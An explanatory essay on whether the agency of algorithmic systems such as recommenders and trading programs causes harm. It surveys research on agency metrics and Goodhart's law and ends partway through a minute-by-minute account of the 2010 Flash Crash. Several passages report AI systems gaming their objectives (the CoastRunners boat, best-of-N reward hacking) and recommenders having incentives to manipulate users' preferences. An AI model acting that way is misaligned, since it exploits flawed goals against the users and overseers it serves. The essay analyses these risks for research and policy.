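# Recommender and Trading Algorithms as Evidence That Agency Causes Harm

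## The claim that agency causes harm and the cases cited for it

The agency of an algorithmic system is the degree to which it works towards an objective without step-by-step instructions or a person approving each action. Some AI risk researchers hold that harm tends to grow with agency. They mean harm that spreads through a whole society or market and may appear long after its cause. They point to the software that orders social media feeds, trades shares and sets rents for signs that this is already happening. Critics answer that people chose each system's objective and how closely to monitor it, so the harms attributed to these systems could count as ordinary human failures.

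The disagreement matters for regulation. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility of barring systems above some threshold of agency from certain sectors, such as finance, health care or criminal justice. Such a rule makes sense only if agency causes some of the harm, or at least reliably accompanies it.

### Recommenders and trading algorithms

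A recommender is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. It uses records of what this user and others did before to estimate how likely the user is to click on an item, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. It combines these estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the screen. Engineers decide what the score should reward, which is called the system's objective. On commercial platforms the objective is often a measure of such activity, called engagement, which companies can record easily and turn into advertising revenue. Wolfram (2019), in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, calls Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter "automated content selection businesses" and points out that their money comes from advertisers, not from users. In the simplest design, each score concerns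 only the user's next response. Some platforms instead use reinforcement learning, which trains the system by trial and error to increase a reward. That reward can be the total of a user's activity over many visits.

A trading algorithm sets the timing, price and quantity of orders on an exchange and sends them without a person approving each one. One common type, described in *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024), carries out a large order for an investor. A single huge sale would push the price down, so the program splits the order into very small pieces, sends one every couple of minutes and adjusts the price as it goes. High-frequency trading firms use other programs to trade at very short intervals and hold positions briefly. A trading program does not have to learn anything. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) describes a hypothetical program that buys shares in the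 best company available, by criteria that its programmers have written out in full. If two companies tie, the program might prompt its user to choose, take the first in alphabetical order or draw a random number. A version that does not prompt the user needs less human intervention, but a programmer still wrote every rule in it.

### Four characteristics that raise agency

Chan and 21 co-authors published their paper in June 2023, for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. Instead they list four characteristics which, "particularly in combination", tend to increase it:

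- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal that its designers or operators set, without a concrete specification of how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is how far the system's actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far the system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or its predictions reach far ahead.

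Chan and colleagues give the example of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, clicks on results, reads papers, goes through bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would search the web for related work itself, as WebGPT, an early OpenAI language model with a browser, could do to some extent. Chan and colleagues note that the user of such a system no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, and is no longer able to. They compare this to the principal-agent relationship in economics, in which an employer, for example, delegates a task to someone with different information and incentives without telling them how to do it.

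The paper has no scale for any of the four characteristics and no weights for combining them. Its criteria are enough to conclude that the literature-review system has more agency than the search engine, but not to rank a fast program with fixed rules against a slow one that plans. The paper's own example of factory robots raises the same difficulty. Many of these robots run for long periods without an operator, and Chan and colleagues call them highly autonomous but without agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. The example is meant to show that automation alone does not amount to agency. But the narrow reach of the robots' actions is not an explicit criterion in any of the four definitions, and a reader who applied the list strictly would probably credit the robots with a little agency.

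Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, so harm from defective code is not by itself an instance of what they describe. They also separate agency from consciousness and moral responsibility. In their usage, calling a system agentic describes how it operates and does not shift blame from people to the system.

### The existing systems in Chan and colleagues' paper

Most of the paper urges researchers to prepare for systems that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods without human intervention. It says such systems had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". It also cites some systems already in use, and suggests that two of them cause harm.

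The first case is a rent-setting algorithm. Chan and colleagues say, in a single sentence, that recent evidence suggested it "might have significantly contributed" to higher rents across the United States. They use the case to show how decisions that look trivial individually can add up to a large effect that is hard to reverse. They do not use the four characteristics to assess how agentic the algorithm was.

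Chan and colleagues give more space to recommenders, reporting that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put recommenders trained by reinforcement learning into their live products. They write that many speculate about social media's contribution to mental health problems, political polarisation and the spread of fake news, that there is evidence on both sides for many of these, and that the scale of the platforms justifies caution. But they concede that many of these harms do not involve algorithms trained to act over long time horizons. Long-term planning is one of their four characteristics, so much of the familiar complaint about social media does not support their claim, or at least is not evidence about that characteristic.

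The remaining argument is that if a system's reward counts a user's activity far into the future, the system has an incentive to change the user. Chan and colleagues cite Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), who say in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained this way "will have direct incentives to manipulate users", in particular to shift their preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. This incentive is a reason to expect manipulation, but it does not show that any deployed recommender manipulates users. Chan and colleagues say that measuring the effect in real systems is still an open problem.

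The same passage that names the recommenders also lists Google's use of reinforcement learning to run commercial cooling systems and data centres, and Amazon's use of it for supply chains. The paper reports no harm from either. This software is fairly agentic by the paper's own account and does useful work, so any test of whether harm rises with agency would have to include it.

Another example shows how hard it is to separate agency from a badly chosen objective. A system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and kept driving in circles because that earned more points than finishing. Researchers call this reward hacking. Chan and colleagues connect it with agency, especially goal-directedness, since a more capable system is better at finding such loopholes. The result required both the designers' mistake in the scoring and the system's ability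 to exploit it.

The paper does not discuss the two best-known failures in automated trading: the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and the 2012 software failure that nearly ruined the brokerage Knight Capital. It mentions finance only in passing, as a field where other scholars have studied systemic harm and where reward hacking could one day be costly. Chan and colleagues call for metrics of agency so that researchers can gather evidence on when agency "causes or is correlated with observed negative impacts". People who cite the paper as having shown that agency causes harm are therefore claiming more than it does.

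### How trading and feeds entered the argument

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a later report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the Flash Crash one of the best-known historical examples of destabilising dynamics among autonomous agents. It says that trading algorithms fell into a feedback loop, each responding to price movements that the others had produced. Its case study of the event, however, says that more recent studies have concluded that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash, but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

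Hammond and colleagues give speed as the main explanation. They say competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than their overseers can. They add that programs with similar strategies may all sell on the same signal. Neither speed nor similarity is among the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues listed two years earlier. A program that follows a few fixed rules can be very fast and closely resemble other programs.

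*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reuses the case study but attributes the exploitation in 2010 to algorithms "and not AI agents", adding that autonomous agents would likely have more flexible ways of doing the same. On that reading, the crash is an analogy. It shows what simple automation could do and suggests that agents could do worse, which may be a fair warning but is not evidence that agency itself causes harm.

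Writers on law and policy tend to be blunter. Frazier, writing in *Lawfare*, says that rapid trading by a number of high-frequency algorithms, a few of which had "misread" the market, caused the 2010 crash. He also cites an overnight fall of 6 percent in the British pound in 2016, which analysts attributed to algorithmic trading, and a 60 percent jump in the shares of the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2024. Someone had typed 500 basis points instead of 50 in Lyft's earnings report, and trading programs quickly bought shares.

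Frazier's larger worry, an "AI flash crash", comes from Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Gensler predicted a crisis in which many institutions relied on the same model or data supplier. His concern is uniformity, and it would apply equally to a crude formula that everyone used and to a sophisticated agent. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Frazier cites for the opposing view, expects more AI in trading to make a crash less likely, because the number of models will grow and firms will compete by using different ones. If Cowen is right, the remedy might involve more capable software in the market, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more agency means more harm.

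Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) use the word "agency" in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, but in a different sense. They discuss the 2010 crash alongside two other cases. One is MiDAS, the system that Michigan used from 2013 to judge unemployment insurance claims, whose findings of fraud were wrong in an estimated 85 percent of cases. The other is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target political advertising, with effects that Malik and colleagues admit are unclear. Following an earlier scholar, they conclude that technologies "have an agency of their own" in bringing about the unexpected, meaning that a technology can have effects its makers did not intend. This is true of very many tools. MiDAS fits the narrower claim only in part. Lawsuits alleged that it decided insurance claims with no human review, so its impact was direct, but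 Malik and colleagues trace the harm to pre-programmed code that repeated the same mistakes across every applicant, which is close to the opposite of underspecification. They also describe the program at the centre of the crash as buying futures contracts, when it was selling them.

The most influential voice on feeds is probably Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that content-selection algorithms typically aim to maximise clickthrough, the rate at which users click on what they see. He argues that, in pursuit of its long-term objective, such a system will learn to make people more predictable as well as learning what they like, since it can serve more predictable users items they are likely to click on. He thinks this "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

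Some sources make the claim without the hedge. In his statement to US senators, Russell listed manipulation by recommenders that gradually modify people's preferences among the risks from existing AI systems. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes a similar passage from his book *Human Compatible*, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it. *Machine Manipulation*, an article in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, goes further, treating manipulation as "a relatively simple task for present-day AI" and as the foundation of social media platforms.

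Russell's mechanism requires a system that gains from a user's later clicks, so planning ahead plays a part in it. But he blames the objective, and uses social media feeds as an example of giving a machine a fixed goal that leaves out much of what people care about. He wants machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer, learn it from how people behave, and therefore have an incentive to let people switch them off. He does not call for less capable agents. His account of social media therefore only partly supports the claim that agency causes harm, and it supports the claim that bad objectives cause harm at least as well.

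### The objection that people made the choices

Johnson and Verdicchio object to this way of talking. They distinguish a computational artefact, which is the program or robot, from an AI system, which also includes the people who launch, monitor and maintain it and the institutions around them. They call forgetting those people "sociotechnical blindness". They argue that the artefact stays under its designers' control even when nobody can predict its next move, because software and hardware limit what it can do. A Roomba may take any path across the floor, but it cannot climb the walls. When a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter picked up racial slurs from users, only the content of its tweets was surprising. It did not gain unrelated abilities, such as using internet banking, and its designers might have prevented the slurs by testing it or watching it more closely. Johnson and Verdicchio would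 rather ask who delegated which tasks to the machine, and how the people who work within an AI trading system were trained.

Daniel Leufer, who runs the website AI Myths, uses newspaper headlines to make a related point. A headline that says AI can now design cities leaves out the researchers who used machine learning to analyse survey answers about attractive streets and to edit pictures of ugly ones. Naming the researchers lets a reader ask whose opinions they surveyed. The Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 Harmful Myths About AI*, which presents Leufer's project, warns that the myth of AI agency "diffuses accountability" when something goes wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly describe AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

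The objection is strong in the cases above. Someone at each platform chose engagement as the objective, and someone at each trading firm decided what limits to put on a program and who would watch it. Writing in a crash report that an algorithm "misread" the market leaves out these decisions, which are often the ones a regulator could change.

Chan and colleagues reply that they accept nearly all of this. They "strongly agree" that talk of agency can hide human labour and human decisions, and they want companies, developers and regulators held to account. But they draw the opposite conclusion about the word. They point to employment law, under which an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent. They also think denying that machines have agency is itself harmful, because people who consider machine agency impossible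 will not notice when they are handing over their own. They chiefly want to correct the view that developers have full control of what their systems do, and they quote Johnson and Verdicchio as an example of it.

The two sides are close on that last point. Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research as building artefacts that reach a goal "without having their course of action fully specified by a human programmer", which is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues mean by underspecification, and accept that autonomy comes in degrees and makes a machine harder to predict. But they arguably go wrong when they infer that people control a machine because its behaviour has limits. People can know that a chatbot can only tweet without knowing which tweets it will send, and in the Microsoft case all the harm occurred within that limit.

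Timaite and Castelle make a more radical criticism in *Agents without Agency* (2025), which singles out Chan and colleagues. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, and that it can vary with the observer. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". If they are right, nobody could build the metrics that Chan and colleagues ask for. They also note that researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI have taken up the idea of increasing agency, and that technology companies stand to gain if the public blames an opaque model for what its developer did.

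The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but the argument about measurement is a stronger objection to the word "agency" than to the list. An auditor can check whether a person approves each order before it reaches an exchange, and over what period a recommender's reward adds up clicks, whatever anyone calls the result. Other scholars remain comfortable with the word. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write of AI systems exercising "some degree of agency", by which they mean a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

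The reply from Chan and colleagues handles the question of blame well, since a company can be fully responsible for a system whose behaviour it did not specify, but it gives much less support to the causal claim. Showing that agency made the harm worse would require comparing systems that differ in agency but pursue the same objective under the same supervision. Neither the paper nor the works that introduced trading algorithms and feeds as examples make that comparison.

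## How to separate agency from objectives and oversight

Assessors can rarely find systems that differ only in agency, so they usually have to reconstruct the comparison from other evidence. To isolate agency, they need to hold constant the system's objective and its oversight, meaning the limits, alerts, reviews and stop procedures people use to detect and halt harmful behaviour. They first grade the system's agency, then ask what would have happened if only the agency, only the objective or only the oversight had been different, and finally judge how strong the evidence is for each answer.

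### Grading the system

A rough scale, with three levels for each of the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues, is enough to compare many systems:

| Characteristic | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People wrote every rule | People wrote the rules, but a learned model supplies some of the inputs | People supplied only a goal, and the system learned how to reach it |
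| Directness of impact | A person approves each action | A person approves some actions | Actions take effect with nobody in between |
| Goal-directedness | No measured quantity guides the output | A hand-set formula loosely tracks a quantity | The system selects whatever scores highest on a quantity |
| Long-term planning | Each decision ignores later ones | A fixed schedule or budget links decisions | The system weighs effects over many steps |

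Each grade needs a reason that someone else could check, such as a line in a design document. A feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, is low on underspecification, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It is high on directness of impact, because nobody checks the order before the user sees it. A feed that predicts the user's next click and sorts posts by that prediction has the same grades for directness and long-term planning, but is high on goal-directedness. It is medium on underspecification, because engineers wrote the sorting rule but a model learned what attracts clicks.

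The click-sorting feed is at least as high on every characteristic, so it has more agency. When one system grades higher on some characteristics and lower on others, the assessor should leave the two unranked, since nobody has established how to weigh planning against directness. It is also best to grade the systems before studying the harm, because someone who already knows that a program lost a fortune will be tempted to describe it as more independent than it was.

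A different list could produce different grades. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency across memory, context and intent. A trading program that keeps updating itself from market data would score higher on that list than one with fixed settings. On Chan and colleagues' list, updating counts only if it raises one of the characteristics on it. Lassiter and Bent also note that "agent" has no standard definition and that leading AI companies emphasise different properties when they use the term.

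### Formal tests of agency

Researchers have tried to replace these judgements with exact definitions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit passes this test, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

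Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time, and the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it was choosing its direction for the consequences. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. A mouse that wants the cheese will then choose the direction away from it, because slipping will usually carry it to the cheese. To check that the mouse wants the cheese and not a particular square, the experimenter breaks the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted to reach a square only to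 get the cheese.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what is included in it. A thermostat alone fails the test, because it would keep operating as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that for most systems produced by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally is not once its settings are frozen. Including the engineers makes it hard to separate agency from human choices, because almost any well-designed object then passes the test and the engineers' choice of objective becomes part of the agent. An assessor would do better to include only the software and any automatic retraining, and to count the engineers' decisions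 separately.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, address a narrower matter, which is whether a system could gain by controlling some particular thing. Their method starts with a diagram of causes. For a recommender, the smallest useful version has three boxes in a row:

posts shown → user's opinion → clicks

Another arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people also click on posts that don't change their minds. The posts are the system's decision, and the clicks are its objective. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the objective. Opinion lies on such a path, so an incentive to control it is possible. Whether the incentive exists depends on the actual numbers, and the method does not measure its strength.

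Everitt and colleagues propose changing the recommender's objective. Instead of rewarding the system for real clicks, engineers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues doubt that a diagram of this design is enough to establish that. If engineers build the click model from past data in the usual way, the data already include people whose opinions shifted after seeing earlier posts, and the system can still end up adapting to how people are influenced. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click. Two engineers could therefore draw the same diagram and build systems with different incentives.

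Neither method produces a degree of agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a number for one of the four characteristics. It measures how well we can predict what a system does by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. From a range of imaginary mice that pursue the cheese with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible, the method selects the one that best predicts the real mouse's moves. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to those moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores zero.

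A high goal-directedness score does not mean that the goal is good. A recommender that reliably improved its users' lives could score as high as one that reliably made them angry, which helps an assessor keep agency and objectives apart. But the maximum score rises with the number of options, so raw scores are not comparable between a feed that picks from thousands of posts and a program that can only buy, sell or wait. The score also depends heavily on which variables the researcher measures. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score may only mean that the researcher did not measure what the system was pursuing.

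### Why deployed systems rarely supply the data

Applying the test from Kenton and colleagues to a recommender would require changing how users react to posts, retraining the system on the changed users, and checking whether its recommendations differed. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues requires running alternative policies in the same environment, and they state that records of past behaviour are not enough. A trading log, for example, does not show how other traders would have responded to a different program. A company could run such experiments on simulated users or a simulated market, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulation was accurate.

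Everitt and colleagues' method requires less. Engineers can often draw much of the diagram from the system's design, and so could an outsider with the design documents. But the documents won't establish whether the posts change anyone's opinion, and the arrow from posts to opinions is usually the one in dispute.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better data would help. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that no objective measurement of goal-directedness is possible. The mouse's movements may fit equally well with seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in the maze, each watching the other. Whether a move away from the cheese is a bluff or a mistake then depends on what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Trading programs that react to one another's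 orders pose much the same problem. In an experiment, they also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the networks' internal settings could not identify which task each had learned. This is evidence against one simple way of inferring goals from a network's internal settings, but other ways might do better.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the doubt to agency as a whole. It argues that calling something an agent depends on four choices: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as causing its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than the system. An assessor can compare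 two feeds without settling that disagreement, and the comparison is still informative if the assessor writes down the boundary and the goal and uses the same ones for both. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

### Changing one factor at a time

With the system graded, the assessor imagines three other histories, each of which differs from the real one in a single respect:

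- **Less agency:** the system keeps its objective and its overseers, but one of its grades drops. It might follow written rules, wait for approval or consider only the next step.
- **A better objective:** the system keeps its abilities and its overseers, but pursues a quantity closer to what people want.
- **Stronger oversight:** the software stays the same, but it runs under tighter limits, or staff notice trouble sooner and can stop it.

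Changes in agency can be hard to separate from changes in oversight. A person who approves every trade makes the program's impact less direct and also oversees it. A workable rule is to count approval before each action as lower agency, and to count limits, alerts and stop procedures as oversight when the system otherwise runs by itself. Another assessor might classify these differently, which may explain some of the disagreement about whether agency or poor supervision caused a harm.

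Goal-directedness is also hard to separate from the objective. A company that replaces an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one removes the objective instead of improving it, so any benefit could come from the system being less goal-directed or from it no longer pursuing engagement. Training the same kind of model to predict which posts users will later say were worth their time changes the objective and little else.

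A harm may have more than one necessary cause. If a trading loss required both a program that took excessive risks and a missing limit, fixing either would have prevented it, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

### A numerical model of search, proxy and review

A proxy is a measurable objective that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A small model shows how a proxy interacts with the power of the system pursuing it.

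Suppose every item a recommender could show has a value v and an outrage level r, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Users engage with both, but more with outrage, so engagement is v + 2r. Outrage is bad for users, so their benefit is v − r. A random item has an expected benefit of zero. The recommender compares a number of items and shows the most engaging one.

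The variance of engagement is 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The covariance of benefit and engagement is 1 − 2 = −1. For normal variables, an item's expected benefit given its engagement score is that score times the covariance divided by the variance, or −1/5 of the score. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. The most engaging of 10 items therefore has an average engagement of about 3.44 and an expected benefit of about −0.69. For 1,000 items, the figures are about 7.25 and −1.45.

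The winning items are more valuable than average, by 0.69 in the smaller search and 1.45 in the larger one, but their outrage exceeds the average by twice as much. A company that measured only the value of what it showed would see steady improvement.

The same model can represent changes to the objective and to oversight. A recommender with the right objective would pick items directly by their benefit. A reviewer might replace half of the picks with random items, or might recognise every pick that does more harm than good and replace only those.

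| How the item is chosen | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, no review | −0.69 | −1.45 |
| By engagement, half of the picks replaced at random | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| By engagement, every harmful pick replaced at random | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| By benefit | +2.18 | +4.58 |

In the worst case, the algorithm searches 1,000 items and picks by engagement. Cutting the search to 10 items removes a little over half of the loss, and the reviewer who replaces half of the picks removes exactly half. A better objective removes all of it, but so would showing items at random instead of searching. These percentages add up to far more than 100 because the loss requires both a bad proxy and a search that exploits it, so in this model the harm can't be attributed to agency or the objective alone.

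The remedies are still not equally good. Abandoning the search brings the expected benefit to zero. Even a reviewer who never misses a harmful pick brings it only slightly above zero, because the reviewer has to replace about 86 percent of the picks. With the right objective, the wider search more than doubles the benefit.

The model's result also depends on how much weight the engagement score gives to outrage (r) relative to value (v). If engagement were v + 0.5r, people would still be drawn to outrage, but the expected benefit would be +0.69 from searching 10 items and +1.45 from searching 1,000. If it were v + r, the breadth of the search would make no difference. More search does harm only when outrage has more weight than value. "More agency means more harm" could therefore be true of one platform and false of another that ran identical software with a slightly different score.

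### How far the model carries over

The proxy in this example is negatively correlated with benefit from the start (about −0.32 across all items), whereas companies tend to choose proxies that look sensible at first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study that more typical case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and find that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, the correlation can turn negative, and further selection makes things worse. They estimate that in such cases, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive even when the correlation between measure and goal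 is 0.99.

The error in the worked example, 3r, is not independent of benefit, so those results do not apply to it directly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. This is probably right for social media, where the quality that inflates a post's score may also be what harms the reader.

Experiments with AI models show a similar pattern. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N candidate answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. Researchers can raise N without changing the model or the scorer, which is very close to changing one factor at a time. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25 percent of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. The chosen answers got worse once N rose above 16.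 *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in robot-control models, too, raising N increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high. With N at 75, the researchers tried choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

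These experiments are good evidence that wider search can make a flawed objective more harmful. They are less clearly evidence about agency. Chan and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a system has more possible solutions to search when nobody has told it how to do a task, and they cite the confusing but effective move 37 that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. But search breadth captures only part of underspecification and goal-directedness. A search engine ranks an enormous number of pages, yet it was the less agentic system in their example. A trading program with three fixed rules searches nothing and can still act directly on a market. The recommender in the example does not plan, and the items and the user stay the same whatever it does, so the model cannot represent a system that changes its users.

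*Embedded Agency* lists four ways a proxy can fail, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, and only one of them involves an agent. In regressional failure, the top-scoring option owes part of its score to luck or error. In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scorer that learns to give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting the highest-scoring answers makes them longer without making them better. All three failures can happen when a spreadsheet sorts a column. The fourth, adversarial failure, involves an agent that deliberately games the proxy. That agent may be a person, such as a publisher who writes angrier headlines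 because the ranking rewards them.

### Ranking the evidence

An anecdote, such as a news story about a teenager and a social media feed, can suggest what to look for, but it shows at most that a system and a harm occurred together. Research on language models has had the same problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

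A post-mortem gives better evidence, because investigators with logs and interviews can establish the order of events and sometimes rule out an explanation, for example by showing that the program had no learned component. They can often judge oversight well, since they can see from the records when an alert went off and what staff did next. But their account of what would have happened otherwise is still an inference from one case, made by people who know how it ended.

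Before-and-after comparisons use an actual change, such as a new ranking formula or trading rule. But other things change in the same months. An election might begin, or users might leave. A comparison group that did not get the change helps if both groups would have followed the same course without it.

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the altered system, so the groups differ on average only in that respect. Such trials are normally the strongest evidence, but they are less suited to testing the claim about agency. A trial that changes some users' feeds for a few weeks will miss much of the harm that is diffuse or slow to appear. For example, if publishers write angrier headlines to suit the ranking, people in both groups read them. For effects on a whole market or platform, a careful before-and-after comparison may be more informative than a flawless trial on individuals.

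Mathematical models do not belong in this ranking of evidence, since they show what follows from their assumptions, not whether the assumptions hold. The assessor also has to rank the evidence separately for agency, objective and oversight. A large trial comparing two feeds, one with a better objective, is excellent evidence about the objective, but it provides no evidence about agency if both feeds plan equally far ahead and act equally directly.

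## Tracing the causes of the 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down about 4 percent for the day when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. They regained most of that almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. No economic news could explain the plunge, so investigators looked for the cause in the trading itself. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading, published their findings on 30 September 2010.

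The staff did not set out to determine whether the software's agency made the fall worse or whether bad instructions and weak limits account for it, so an assessor has to work that out from what the staff recorded in their report.

Some claims in the official post-mortem are better supported than others. The times, prices and quantities come from exchange records, and later critics have mostly accepted them. The firms' stated reasons for leaving the market come from interviews, and the firms had an interest in sounding prudent. The claims about causes are the staff's own inferences, often carefully worded. One of the staff's main lessons is that automated execution of a large sell order "can trigger extreme price movements" in a stressed market, which leaves open how much of this fall the order caused.

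Which official document a writer relies on also matters, because the CFTC's web page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists three. The first, CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out 12 days after the crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the staff then thought the fall in futures might have resulted from the turmoil rather than triggered it. The second, the September findings, is the one to use for causes. The third, from February 2011, contains recommendations.

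### The afternoon minute by minute

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and tracks the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself quickly against a falling market. The closest equivalent on the stock exchanges is SPY, a fund whose shares track the same index.

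This sequence follows the report's executive summary, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted in edited form. Times are Eastern; documents from the exchange use Chicago time, which is an hour earlier. Worry about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The market therefore had much less liquidity, meaning buying and selling interest near the current price, to absorb a large sale.

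| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| By 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who were probably among the first buyers, hold about 3,300 more contracts than they have sold |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these. In total they trade nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33 percent of the volume. The price falls about 3 percent |
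| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely by buying from and reselling to each other, and end up with only about 200 more than before. The price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes |

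By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, but other traders were selling too. The staff call traders "fundamental" if they want to build up or reduce a position rather than buy and resell within the day. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers as a group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000.

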